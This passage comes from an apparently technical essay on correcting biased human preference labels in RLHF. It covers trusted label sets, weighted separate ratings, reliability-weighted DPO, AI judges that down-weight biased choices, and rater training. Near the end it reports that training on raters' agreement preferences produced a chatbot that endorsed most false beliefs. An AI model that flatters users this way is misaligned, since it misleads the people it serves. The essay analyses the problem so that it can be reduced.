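| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Once agreement fell to 66 per cent, simply pooling the labels produced a worse reward model than using the trusted labels alone. The gain in the last row is odd, because the cheap labels there came from an untrained model and contained no information about preferences. Steadier training may explain the gain.

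In these experiments, people supplied the trusted labels and AI models supplied the biased ones. To correct human raters, a developer would need experts with more time and better tools, and would need the ordinary raters to label the same pairs as the experts. If the experts also like long answers, the method will preserve that preference.

### Separate scores with open weights

A developer can also ask for separate ratings of accuracy and completeness and combine them with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. This replaces the raters' implicit weights with a written formula that is easy to inspect and change. The low-rank method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* fixes the learned scores, then fits a new person's weights from a few comparisons. The same step could fit the weights to a small trusted set.

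Hosking and colleagues found that a rater's overall impression leaks into each separate rating, but the loss may be tolerable. Suppose that raters add half of their overall judgment, including its bias towards length, to both their accuracy and completeness ratings. The combined score then has weights of 1.08, 0.88 and 0.56, and G is 0.93. That is much better than 0.57, but length still has considerable weight, and optimisation will exploit it. No published experiment seems to compare this approach with single preference labels on matching.

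### Doubting individual labels

Some corrections estimate how trustworthy each comparison is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every label a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label matches the true preference. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. This is the earlier flip formula with a separate error rate for each pair. To estimate the weights, the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and gives lower weights to the minority that do not fit. In the length example, nearly all the labels fit a score that rewards length, so the method would lower few of their weights.

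It therefore takes outside information to spot a shared bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge. It estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a known bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "a bank teller". The label then gets a weight of

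1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how abruptly it falls. Because D depends on the response the rater chose, a label keeps its full weight when the rater avoids the trap. Those are the most useful labels in the length example too, where choices of the shorter response were 96 per cent correct.

The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The weights on the biased labels must therefore be less than a third of those on the sound labels to keep the biased labels from outweighing them. On 2,900 held-out prompts covering many biases, a language model trained this way gave the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. With one fixed weight for all labels, it was right about 2 per cent of the time, because a constant only rescales the scores.

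The gain depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed weight. For the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where its verdicts were reversed, so this method too depends on a small trusted set. The test questions all had known answers, and nobody has shown that an AI judge can tell when a rater chose a travel plan only for its length.

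*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains that comparison labels alone generally cannot separate what raters value from what they notice and what they pick by default. In a study of visual comparisons, response times and eye movements helped distinguish close calls from differences that were hard to see. A labelling interface could record at least the response times.

### Teaching raters the weights

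It may be easier to prevent the mismatch than to correct it. The studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected include 163 tasks with results from both the start and the end of training. Over an average of 103 practice trials, achievement rose by 0.18, and the product of matching and consistency (G R_s) rose by 0.20. The type of feedback mattered. Outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each judgment, cognitive feedback describes the weights they have been using, and task information describes the weights they should be using. In regressions that controlled for people's starting level, task information reliably improved G R_s, but there was no evidence that the other two helped.

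Many rating projects give raters the less useful kind of feedback, such as the share of their labels that match a reference. By this evidence, it would be better to tell them that accuracy matters somewhat more than completeness, that length does not matter, and how often the longer response is better. If this moved the raters in the example halfway to the right weights, G would rise to 0.89, and a reward model trained on their labels would pick the better response in 85 per cent of pairs. Most of the studies used far simpler tasks than comparing chatbot responses, so the real effect could be smaller.

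In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether teaching people a rule for judging changes the preferences they give for AI training. Participants compared two routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where coins added points and each move subtracted one. The researchers taught one group to judge a route by the points it collected and another to judge it by how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. The ten people in each group then labelled 50 pairs each. Both groups' labels followed the taught rule significantly better than an untrained group's labels did.

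The rewards learned from these labels did not always improve. Rewards learned from raters trained in the second rule produced near-optimal routes more often than those from untrained raters, while rewards from raters trained in the first rule did comparatively poorly. So raters can follow a rule more closely without giving better information. The training also transferred poorly: when participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game, only the first rule changed their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the second rule while learning a new game was too tiring. Raters who move between medicine, poetry and code may need instructions and practice for each.

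### Whose weights are right?

One could object that all of these remedies replace the raters' values with the developer's. If raters like long answers, perhaps people want them, and a weight of zero on length just reflects the developer's taste. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal, since longer answers may be more informative.

Whether mismatched cue weights are errors depends on why the developer hired raters. If the developer wants the raters' own values, their weights are what the project set out to measure, and there is nothing to correct. But a rater who picks the wrong answer about a drug dose because it is longer still wants the correct dose, and would presumably be glad to have the mistake corrected.

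Horter and colleagues concede that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. No experiment establishes the right weight for warmth or detail, so this defence does not cover those preferences. In such cases a developer can show raters the pattern in their choices and ask whether they endorse it. If they do, the weight should stay. Training raters also risks paternalism, but raters know which rule they have been trained to follow and can object to it, whereas they cannot see a correction applied after labelling.

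Leaving the weights alone does not guarantee that the chatbot will behave as the raters would want, either. In the agreement example, raters preferred the agreeing response only 55 per cent of the time, but training on those preferences produced a chatbot that endorsed 76 per cent of false beliefs. The raters had compared pairs of responses and never judged the resulting chatbot. Even when their preference is legitimate, the developer has to decide how strongly the chatbot should follow it, and could ask the same raters to judge the trained chatbot's responses before releasing it.
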